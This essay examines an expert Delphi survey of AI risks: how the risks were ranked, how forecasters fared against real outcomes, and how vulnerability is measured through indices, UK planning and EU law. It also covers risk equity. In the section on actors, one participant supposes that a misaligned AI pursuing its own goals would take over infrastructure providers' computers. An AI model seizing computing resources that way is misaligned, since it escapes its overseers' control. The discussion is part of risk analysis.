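Everyone on the panel could pick up to three top concerns, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each).

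These results are also close. Of the 272 people on the panel, about 73 (26.8%) chose the first-place risk and about 59 (21.6%) chose the fifth, a difference of only 14 people. Almost three-quarters of the panel did not choose the most popular risk.

Two of the five most severe risks, competitive dynamics and false information, are missing from the five most common concerns. The gap is bigger for overreliance on AI, which ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks that came easily to mind, or that their concerns included things the severity scale does not measure well. Both explanations seem plausible. A person who depends emotionally on a chatbot may suffer psychological harm, but the scale has no area for it.

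The question about concerns avoids the problem of comparing different panels, but it does not require a probability or define what makes a risk concerning, so some people may choose the worst possible disaster and others the harm they see most often. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both lists, which makes their high position more convincing than if they were on only one.

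### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The probabilities of the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe can't simply be added, because even 10% each would total 180%. If the risks were independent, so that one catastrophe didn't change the chance of another, 10% each would give 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

The experts were not asked for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and their separate ratings are compatible with anything from 21.5% to nearly 100%, depending on how much the categories overlap. The overall chance would be only 21.5% if every catastrophe from the other 23 risks were also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues could have narrowed this range by also asking for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe of any kind.

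### Whether experts' forecasts are accurate

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Testing this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that feedback on forecasts of humanity's worst risks comes slowly, which makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for them.

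Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 20% chance by 2030, another gives it 2%, and a reader starts out trusting them equally. If no catastrophe happens by then, the chance that the more optimistic expert had the better forecast rises only from 50% to 55% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.80)), so the reader would have learned little about which expert to trust. If a catastrophe does happen, the chance that the pessimist had the better forecast rises to 91%, but by then knowing this would be of little use.

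Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence, for example by comparing specialists with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. That record mostly covers short periods. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

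The best-known comparison is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate.

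Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. This table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

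These results weaken the case for preferring superforecasters when the question depends on how fast AI improves, but they do not show that specialists are right about catastrophes. A person can correctly expect AI to become very capable and still overestimate the damage it will do. Specialists also overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did, so they may simply expect faster change in their own fields.

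Two other findings bear on the Delphi study. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a good reason to ask a large panel. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. An expert who gives every disaster a substantial chance would score badly on such questions.

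The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate forecasters would not settle who is right about catastrophe. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people in two groups, a concerned group of specialists and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

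Saeri and colleagues accept that forecasters with a good record may be better calibrated than the specialists they surveyed. They cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. But they argue that generalists don't know enough to compare 24 technical risks. This is a reasonable argument for having specialists rank the risks, but it gives less reason to trust the percentages they assign.

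### What counts as a catastrophe in other surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its experts take some care, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers on catastrophic risk from May and June 2026. They are hard to compare with the Delphi results because each survey defines the disaster differently:

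| Survey | What counts | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or another top-level harm, from dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Earlier forecasting tournaments | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| LEAP, major harm | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters (medians) |
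| LEAP, global catastrophe | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (expert medians) |

An expert could give 21.5% to the first kind of event and 0.1% to the second without contradiction, because the second requires 800 times as many deaths and financial losses don't count towards it.

The LEAP question about major harm allows a more useful comparison. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event would happen by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050. Multiplying that by each group's median chance of the event happening by 2050 gives a rough overall chance by 2031 of 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

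The LEAP figure is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. If the two panels agreed, it should probably be higher than the Delphi figure for any single risk, because the LEAP question covers every kind of AI-driven event, requires only 50 deaths, and has the same financial threshold.

Some of the difference comes from the definitions. The Delphi scale also counts harms such as the collapse of democracy, and experts may have added up many small losses over five years. For example, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five years at that rate would cost about $100 billion in reported US losses alone. Only the part due to AI should count, but an expert could expect a "catastrophic" total without expecting any single disaster. The Delphi study's use of means may also explain some of the difference.

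Even so, the comparison is another reason not to read the Delphi percentages as chances of mass death. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. By that standard, 2% and 20% would be consistent, although a government might respond to them very differently.

A question's wording can cause confusion even within one survey. An early LEAP question about the speed of AI progress asked experts to predict how panel members would later judge events. Critics argued that the answers were not simply probabilities of those events, and the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

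### AI researchers and the public

The Delphi panel consists of people who study AI risk. Researchers who work on AI more generally may have different priorities, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024, analysed 4,260 responses, and compared some of the answers with 2023 surveys of the British public.

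Researchers were much more positive about AI overall than the public. Only 9% of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, while 36% of the public expected none.

The public and the researchers agreed more about harms. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list of possible negative effects. The public's next most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

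The researchers could also name the one thing that worried them most. The most common answers concerned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning extinction or another irreversible catastrophe, accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present these results as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to speculative, long-term dangers.

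The figure for existential risk is low partly because answers about alignment and control were counted separately, at 4.0%. Combining the two categories would give up to 7.4%, enough for fourth place, just ahead of jobs. Respondents could also name only one worry. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The survey therefore shows that AI researchers have varied concerns, but not that they consider existential catastrophe unlikely.

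The comparison has other limits. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain, although British researchers did not differ substantially from the rest. The response rate was only 7.6%. The survey came out in March 2026, but its fieldwork took place before many of the recent advances in AI.

The public is not always more pessimistic than experts. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave it 62%. People can dislike what AI is doing to their lives without expecting a disaster, and experts who do expect one can still believe that AI will do more good than harm.

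### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

AI changed a great deal in the year after the first Delphi round. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. The question covered 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AI solved one of the problems within about a year, before the earliest of those dates. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within 88 hours.

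AI advanced faster than experts had expected on biological risk, much as it did in the 2022 tournament. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI had already reached a capability that most of the biosecurity experts it surveyed did not expect before 2030. These experts thought such capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. If the Delphi experts also expected slower progress, their estimates for weapons may have been too low when they gave them.

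Forecasts of AI's importance rose slightly during 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants, including members of the public, stayed within one level of their first answer.

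Some measurements became outdated while the survey was still open. When it opened on April 20, the best AI system could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, a new result put the figure at 3.1 hours.

Experts can also reverse their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. During 2025, three researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their dates later, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again. The Delphi experts answered in the autumn of 2025, so if their views shifted in the same way, they may have expected slower progress than they would have a few months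 later.

Faster AI progress would leave the ranking of risks unchanged if it doubled every probability, but it probably affects some risks more than others. A model that can work alone for longer is more useful for cyberattacks and harder to supervise, but it may not make discrimination any more common. LEAP experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. They thought an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress.

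Lists of worries may change even faster than probability estimates. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how investors first feared that AI would not work well enough. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked so well it would destroy software companies, and by September they feared that AI firms were overvalued. Answers to a survey of top concerns could shift in the same way even if the underlying risks had barely changed.

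Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot and suggest asking experts repeatedly as AI develops. Repeating the full survey every few months would be a lot of work for the experts, but a shorter version could ask the same people about only the ten or so most severe risks after a major advance. If different people answered, the average could change even if no expert had changed their mind.

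AI systems could make frequent updates cheaper. One won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and the Hindustan Times reports that AI had by then matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. AI systems have less of a record on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else were true. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and experts still considered them weaker than the best human forecasters. The Delphi study's severity questions were conditional, since they asked how much harm AI would cause if governments and companies added no safeguards or some safeguards.

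## Measuring who is vulnerable

A ranking of risks by severity does not show whom each risk would hurt most. Researchers and governments study this in three main ways. Expert surveys can compare industries, and indexes that combine statistics about countries or neighbourhoods can compare places. Assessments of a single AI system and the people it affects, which are often required by law, can identify vulnerable groups such as children or benefit claimants.

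### How the Delphi experts rated actors and sectors

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each AI risk, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). These are the usual median ratings for five of them:

| Actor | Who belongs to it | Usual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | People and organisations that use or rely on AI without changing it much | 4–5 |
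| Affected stakeholders | People and organisations that AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly | 4–5 |
| General-purpose developers | Companies that create models for many uses | 3–4 |
| Specialised developers | Companies that create AI for one industry or task | 3–4 |
| Infrastructure providers | Suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data | 2 |

The other two are deployers, which put AI into products and services, and governance actors, which write or enforce the rules. MIT's *Delphi findings* explains that all these ratings concern who is likely to suffer. A separate question covered who should act.

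Developers received middling ratings because they face lawsuits, damaged reputations and new regulation more than direct harm. Infrastructure providers received a low overall rating, but it understates their vulnerability to some of the worst risks. They scored higher than usual for four risks: environmental harm, AI security vulnerabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous capabilities. One participant also considered them extremely vulnerable to misaligned AI, because a system pursuing its own goals would gain so much by taking over their computers.

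Experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy. Information, national security, and finance and insurance came out as the most vulnerable across most risks. "Information" here means publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Different risks drove the high ratings in each sector:

| Sector | Risks with high vulnerability ratings |
|---|---|
| Information | Disinformation and influence; loss of privacy |
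| National security | Dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | Fraud and scams; AI security vulnerabilities; AI system failures |
| Health care | Loss of privacy; discrimination; overreliance and unsafe use |

Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts had medians of only 2 to 3. Saeri and colleagues describe these sectors as using less AI. Low use protects a farm from a faulty AI tool, but not from other people's AI. Criminals can use AI to write malware against a food distributor that has never bought an AI product, and an engineered pathogen would infect the distributor's staff as easily as anyone else.

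The study defines exposure only as contact with AI systems or dependence on them. An expert who applied that definition literally would have rated the food distributor as barely exposed, however much damage the malware could do.

### Where the experts agreed

Experts agreed most at the top of the scale, reaching consensus on 81% of the actor–risk pairs with a median rating of 5 but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable but differ about intermediate cases.

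That conclusion depends partly on the definition of consensus, and the paper gives three versions. All three require at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median, which is the only requirement in the results section. The methods section also requires more than 60% of experts to have chosen the median itself, while the supplement sets that threshold at more than 50%.

Suppose that 100 experts rate each of two actors:

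| | Answers | Results section | Supplement | Methods section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A, median 3 | 25 chose 2, 50 chose 3, 25 chose 4 | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus |
| Actor B, median 5 | 9 chose 3, 36 chose 4, 55 chose 5 | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus |

The 90% rule alone is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, because a median of 3 allows answers of 2, 3 and 4, while a median of 5 allows only 4 and 5. If the researchers used only this rule, the agreement about extreme vulnerability was harder to reach than it looks.

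The extra condition has the opposite effect. Every rating with a median of 5 passes the supplement's version, because more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require more than half to have chosen 3. If the researchers did apply an extra condition, it could explain part of the gap between 81% and 14%. Recounting the public data under each rule would show whether it does.

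Some disagreement came from how experts defined vulnerability rather than from the facts. Most experts rated AI users highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. One participant objected that only developers and deployers were exposed to such attacks, even though the attacks would harm users. Another thought regulators could not be vulnerable to governance failure, since they would be the ones failing. Rating exposure and sensitivity separately would have shown how often experts agreed about the harm but disagreed about what "vulnerable" means.

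### Roles and sectors are not people

The category "AI users" includes both a multinational bank and a teenager who confides in a chatbot, and "affected stakeholders" could include almost everyone. The ratings therefore cannot show how age, income, disability or nationality changes a person's vulnerability.

An average over a broad group can hide a serious problem. Suppose an AI system handles benefit claims from 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom are disabled. It wrongly rejects 1% of claims from non-disabled people and 20% of claims from disabled people. The overall error rate is only about 2%, but disabled people, who make up 5% of the claimants, receive more than half of the wrongful rejections (1,000 of 1,950).

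One participant in the Delphi study wanted a separate category for people who receive AI-enabled services. The participant considered a bank highly vulnerable to AI bias, but thought an applicant refused a loan because of that bias was extremely vulnerable, despite never using the system. The study's "affected stakeholders" include this applicant, but its finance ratings are about organisations that handle money. A regulator who relied on those ratings could protect banks from lawsuits while overlooking their customers.

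Broad sectors cause a similar problem. MIT lists civic, social and religious organisations under "accommodation, food, and other services", one of the sectors with the lowest ratings. A participant pointed out that this sector includes humanitarian groups such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. In 2022, a cyberattack exposed personal data the committee held on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and families separated by war or migration. A rating that is reasonable for restaurants could badly understate the vulnerability of a charity that keeps records on refugees.

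### Adding the ability to cope

The Delphi ratings also leave out the ability to recover. Two families might lose the same amount of savings to a scam, but one gets a refund from its bank within a week while the other loses its home. The study included a question about how much an actor would be harmed, but no separate question about what help would be available afterwards.

Disaster researchers often score this separately. INFORM, a joint project of the European Commission, UN agencies and humanitarian organisations, rates countries' risk of humanitarian crises. It covers hazards such as earthquakes, epidemics and armed conflict, and it gives each country a score from 0 to 10 on three dimensions:

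- Hazard and exposure is the probability that hazards physically reach people.
- Vulnerability covers social and economic weaknesses, such as poverty, and the number of people in vulnerable groups.
- Lack of coping capacity covers weak institutions and infrastructure, which make it harder to prepare for a disaster and recover from it.

INFORM combines the scores with this formula:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × (vulnerability)^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

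This is the same as multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root. Two invented countries show what the formula does:

| | Hazard and exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Product | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 | 4.0 |
| Country B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 4.0 |

Countries A and B have the same risk score but need different kinds of help. Country A has strong institutions and faces frequent disasters, so it might gain most from flood defences. Country B faces fewer disasters but would handle them less well, so it might do better to invest in hospitals and emergency services. The separate scores are more useful than the total for deciding how to help.

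Halving any one of the three scores lowers the total by about 21%. In principle, a zero on any dimension makes the total risk zero, since an earthquake in an uninhabited desert harms nobody. The developers avoid zeros in practice by adding a small constant.

Japan had the world's highest score for natural hazards in the 2024 index, 8.3, but its low vulnerability and strong coping capacity kept its overall risk to 2.3, which INFORM classes as low.

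INFORM deliberately measures social vulnerability without reference to any particular hazard. This makes countries easier to compare, but it suits AI poorly because a single score would hide differences in who is vulnerable to each harm. Older people, for example, may be more vulnerable to a voice-cloning scam, while younger people may be more vulnerable to losing their first job.

### How much an index depends on its design

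An index also depends on choices about data, weights and formulas. In *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024) tested how much these choices affected the 2024 edition, which used 74 indicators for 191 countries. They recalculated the index 5,000 times, varying the weights by up to 25% and changing the methods for filling in missing data and combining scores.

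The overall results were stable in the simulations, where only 17 countries (9%) most often fell outside their published risk class. The vulnerability scores were less stable, with 19 countries changing class, including the United States and Sweden, which moved from low to medium vulnerability. Vulnerability accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which a country's published score differed from its median simulated score by more than one point.

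One possible reason, according to the auditors, is that the components of INFORM's "vulnerable groups" category do not tend to rise and fall together. An index works best when its components do, because one number can then represent them all. This category's score captures only about half of the variation in the underlying data. A country can have many refugees but little child malnutrition, and an average of the two describes neither well.

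Measuring vulnerability also requires deciding which groups to count. In *The modification of risk assessment ranking when considering the female population*, Shafiq, Muhammad and colleagues (2025) argue that INFORM may have overlooked the specific vulnerabilities of women and children, and they recalculated it for selected countries to account for them. Four leading global indices of climate and disaster risk also rank many countries differently, although they agree more closely about the countries at highest risk.

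Lagüera González and Smallenbroek call statistical soundness necessary but not sufficient. Their audit shows that INFORM's scores don't depend too heavily on its designers' choices, but it does not test whether countries with high scores later suffered more.

### Testing indices against real disasters

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually large test of this kind. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, which is closer to INFORM's coping dimension than to a full measure of vulnerability. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both went on to have very high death tolls.

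The first studies did not support the index. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded early in the pandemic. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores reported a heavier burden of COVID-19, the opposite of what the index should predict.

These comparisons had two weaknesses. Rich countries tend to have both high scores and many old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. They also tested more and recorded deaths more completely. An invented example shows how age alone can reverse the result:

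| | Population over 65 | Deaths per 100,000 people over 65 | Deaths per 100,000 younger people | Deaths per 100,000 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared country | 20% | 400 | 10 | 88 |
| Poorly prepared country | 3% | 1,000 | 25 | 54 |

People in the poorly prepared country were 2.5 times as likely to die in each age group, but its overall death rate was lower because so few of its people were old. If it also recorded only half of its deaths, its official rate would be 27, less than a third of the other country's.

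Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems by using age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Countries with higher preparedness scores then had lower death rates, a relationship that did not appear without these corrections. The study shows that the early judgment of the index was too harsh, but it does not prove that preparedness saved lives, since countries with high scores differ from others in many ways.

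Local indices have had mixed results. Social vulnerability indices combine statistics such as poverty, age, disability and access to a car to identify the places that would need the most help in a disaster. Bakkensen and colleagues (2017) tested five American indices of vulnerability or resilience against records from the south-eastern United States. Four explained property damage as expected, three explained deaths, and only two explained official disaster declarations.

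Rufat and colleagues (2019) tested several models of social vulnerability against the effects of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, accounting for how badly each area flooded. The models explained applications for housing assistance best and property losses poorly. This makes sense because wealthy households have more property to lose and poor ones are more likely to need help. An index that is valid for one purpose can therefore mislead when used for another, so its designers should say which outcome they want to predict.

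No one can yet test an index of vulnerability to AI catastrophes against real cases, because there have been none. Researchers could start with a more common harm, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals. They could score hospitals on their backups, staffing and dependence on software, and then check whether those with worse scores cancelled more appointments after an attack. If the scores did not predict cancellations, researchers would have a strong reason to redesign the index, though accurate predictions would not prove that it worked for an engineered epidemic.

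### How the UK looks for vulnerable people

British emergency planners start from a particular emergency and ask who would be vulnerable in it. The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) describes vulnerability as "not a fixed characteristic". Personal, digital and environmental circumstances all affect it, and an emergency can make people vulnerable who were not before. For example, someone without a car may be safe on most days but unable to leave an area that is about to flood, and a person whose flat overheats may be at risk only in a long heatwave.

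The plan warns planners against considering only groups they already know to be vulnerable. Planners could easily make the same mistake with AI. A healthy 30-year-old who keeps all her money in an app would not appear on any list of vulnerable people, but she might be unable to buy food if an AI-enabled attack shut down electronic payments. Her older neighbour, who keeps cash at home, would manage better for a few days.

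The UK government developed a Risk Vulnerability Tool with the Office for National Statistics to identify areas where many people may need extra support in a given crisis. The UK Government (2026) reports that the tool can now estimate how many people would be disproportionately affected by selected emergencies, and that officials tested it during a national pandemic exercise.

Measuring vulnerability across whole areas has limits. A city district of 50,000 people in which 10% need help contains 5,000 such people, while a village of 2,000 in which 40% need help contains 800. A planner sending out supplies needs the number of people, but a planner deciding where neighbours could look after each other should consider the percentage, because a smaller share of the village is available to help. Planners using either measure can overlook a vulnerable person who lives in an area where few others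 are vulnerable.

In November 2025 the government also gave departments new guidance on assessing how crises affect vulnerable people. It is now reviewing the method behind its national risk assessment, partly to include this guidance and partly to consider several scenarios for each risk. The changes will take effect from 2027. Because the government treats AI as a chronic risk, the changes will probably apply to AI mainly through emergencies it could cause or worsen, such as cyber-attacks.

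### Vulnerability in law

Lawyers usually ask about the relationship between a person and whoever is using an AI system. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a list of "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and the European Commission can add to it. Before doing so, the Commission has to consider several criteria. Four of them concern who would suffer:

- whether the harm could affect many people or fall disproportionately on a particular group
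- whether people depend on the system's result because they cannot reasonably opt out
- whether they are in a vulnerable position relative to the organisation using the system, for example because of its authority or knowledge, their economic or social circumstances, or their age
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the result

The Dutch families whom the tax authority wrongly accused of benefit fraud meet all four conditions. The accusations affected a particular group, the families could not choose a different tax authority, they knew little about how it had selected them, and repayment could not fully reverse the harm. A rating of the public sector's vulnerability would have missed them because the tax authority was never in danger.

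The Act also bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in order to distort that person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. Developers of high-risk systems must consider whether their products are likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Before they start using a system, public bodies and some companies must also identify which groups it is likely to affect.

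The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. The method has four parts, starting with a search for risk factors in the system's design and the setting where people will use it. The assessor then consults people the system could affect. Next, the assessor estimates the likelihood of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, along with its scale, scope and reversibility. Finally, the assessor plans how to reduce the harm.

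Consultation can reveal problems that statistics leave out. A benefits office may know how many of its claimants are disabled, but it may learn only from those claimants that its online form does not work with a screen reader. Consultation is slow, and its results depend on whom the assessor invites. Organisations that run their own assessments also have a reason to find few problems.

These legal methods suit a known system with identifiable users. They are much less useful for an engineered pathogen, where the victims have no relationship with whoever used the AI and nobody will consult them in advance. The methods also produce no score that a government could use to compare countries or industries.

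### Which groups and countries AI harms may reach first

Evidence on who is vulnerable is still patchy, and much of it measures exposure rather than harm. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated that 34% of jobs in high-income countries are in occupations that generative AI could affect, compared with 11% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, the jobs most exposed to automation make up 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, largely because women do more clerical work.

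Some Delphi participants described a similar pattern. One rated clerical, customer support and data entry workers, and people who find work through apps, as very highly vulnerable to falling job quality. The participant rated large companies that use AI as only moderately vulnerable, because their efficiency gains would offset some of the harm. The study places all of these groups in its broad categories of users and affected stakeholders, so the published medians don't show the differences between them.

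Other participants worried more about poorer countries. One described the global south as "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer countries. Another expected speakers of languages with little training data to suffer disproportionately from AI systems that work worse for them, even after companies and governments adopt sensible safeguards. These are individual judgments, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for ratings by country. Only five panel members gave their region as Africa or Latin America and the Caribbean.

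The ILO figures and the participants' concerns are compatible, because exposure is only part of vulnerability. INFORM's formula can show this with invented scores for the effect of AI on jobs:

| | Exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Poor country | 3 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |

A rich country would probably lose jobs to AI sooner than a poor one, and lose more of them. But a worker who lost a job in the poor country might have no savings, unemployment benefit or retraining scheme, so each loss could do more damage.

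The first column would be very different for an engineered epidemic. A contagious pathogen could reach both countries within weeks, whether or not their people used AI. The poor country's younger population might protect it, as happened in some countries during COVID-19, but the pathogen might instead be deadliest to children. A government therefore needs a separate estimate of vulnerability for each of the worst risks, and for some of them it cannot know in advance who will be most vulnerable.

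## Separating how large a risk is from who bears it

Knowing who is vulnerable to a risk isn't enough to determine how high the risk should rank. Two risks can have the same *size* (the total expected harm across everyone) but differ in *distribution* (how that harm, or the chance of it, is divided among people). People who mix the two when ranking risks can count the same vulnerability twice or overlook the ruin of a small country.

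### Three risks with the same expected deaths

Consider an invented island of one million people that faces three risks:

- A spread-out risk: faulty AI software for setting medicine doses gives every islander an independent 0.1% chance of dying.
- A risk with known victims: a software failure will shut down the machines that keep 1,000 particular patients alive, and all of them will die.
- An all-or-nothing risk: an engineered pathogen has a 0.1% chance of reaching the island, where it would kill everyone.

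| | Spread-out | Known victims | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each person's chance of dying | 0.1% | 100% for 1,000 people, zero for the rest | 0.1% |
| Number of deaths | Very probably 940 to 1,060 | Exactly 1,000 | Usually none, but a 0.1% chance of 1 million |
| Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Practically zero | Zero | 0.1% |

*Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person dies, and *societal risk* is the chance of events that kill many people at once. The faulty software and the pathogen pose the same individual risk to each islander, but only the pathogen poses a serious societal risk. The faulty software and the failing machines kill about the same number of people but pose very different individual risks. A register that lists only expected deaths would give all three risks the same score. For this reason, some safety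 regulators set separate limits for individual and societal risk.

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, uses three similar cases from food safety, each with three people and one expected death. Bovens identifies four concerns that an official might have about how people share a risk. Applied to the island, they lead to four different answers about which risk is worst:

| What the official wants to reduce | Worst risk on the island |
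|---|---|
| The chance of a catastrophe | All-or-nothing |
| Inequality in people's chances of dying | Known victims |
| Inequality in how people end up | Spread-out and known victims, about equally |
| The uncertainty each person faces | Spread-out and all-or-nothing, equally |

The last concern seems perverse here, because the 1,000 patients would gain nothing from being certain of their deaths. Bovens agrees that it would be inhumane in food safety, but gives a case where concentrated risk might deserve less attention. If base-jumping and urban cycling kill equal numbers of people, a government could reasonably make cycling safer first, because the few people who base-jump chose a much higher risk. The type of harm matters too, since an official might worry most about catastrophe when people could die, but about inequality when they could lose their savings.

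### Why an even split can make the worst outcome more likely

*Risk equity* is the preference for spreading the chance of harm evenly among people. *Catastrophe aversion* is the preference for a given expected number of deaths to occur in separate events rather than all at once. Both are common reasons for giving a risk more weight than its expected deaths alone. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that the two preferences conflict when an analyst expresses them through a single function of the number of deaths.

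Two people are enough to show why. Ann and Bob face independent risks of dying that always add up to one expected death:

| Ann's risk | Bob's risk | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | 18.75% | 62.5% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Making the risks more equal raises the chance that nobody dies, but it raises the chance that both die by the same amount.

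Let *u*(*n*) be the value an analyst gives to an outcome with *n* deaths. The analyst prefers the even split to Ann's certain death if

¼*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) + ¼*u*(2) > *u*(1),

which simplifies to

*u*(0) − *u*(1) > *u*(1) − *u*(2).

The left side is how much the first death matters, and the right side is how much the second adds. Someone who prefers the even split must therefore treat the second death as less bad than the first, while someone averse to catastrophes must treat it as worse. The same argument works in a larger group if some people are already certain to die, so an analyst who always prefers the even split must treat each further death as less bad than the one before. Keeney calls this attitude "risk prone" because it means accepting a wider range of possible death tolls for the same average.

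An analyst who uses only expected deaths values every death equally and ranks all three rows of the table the same. Keeney concludes that expected deaths and average risk per person, two very common measures, do nothing to promote equity.

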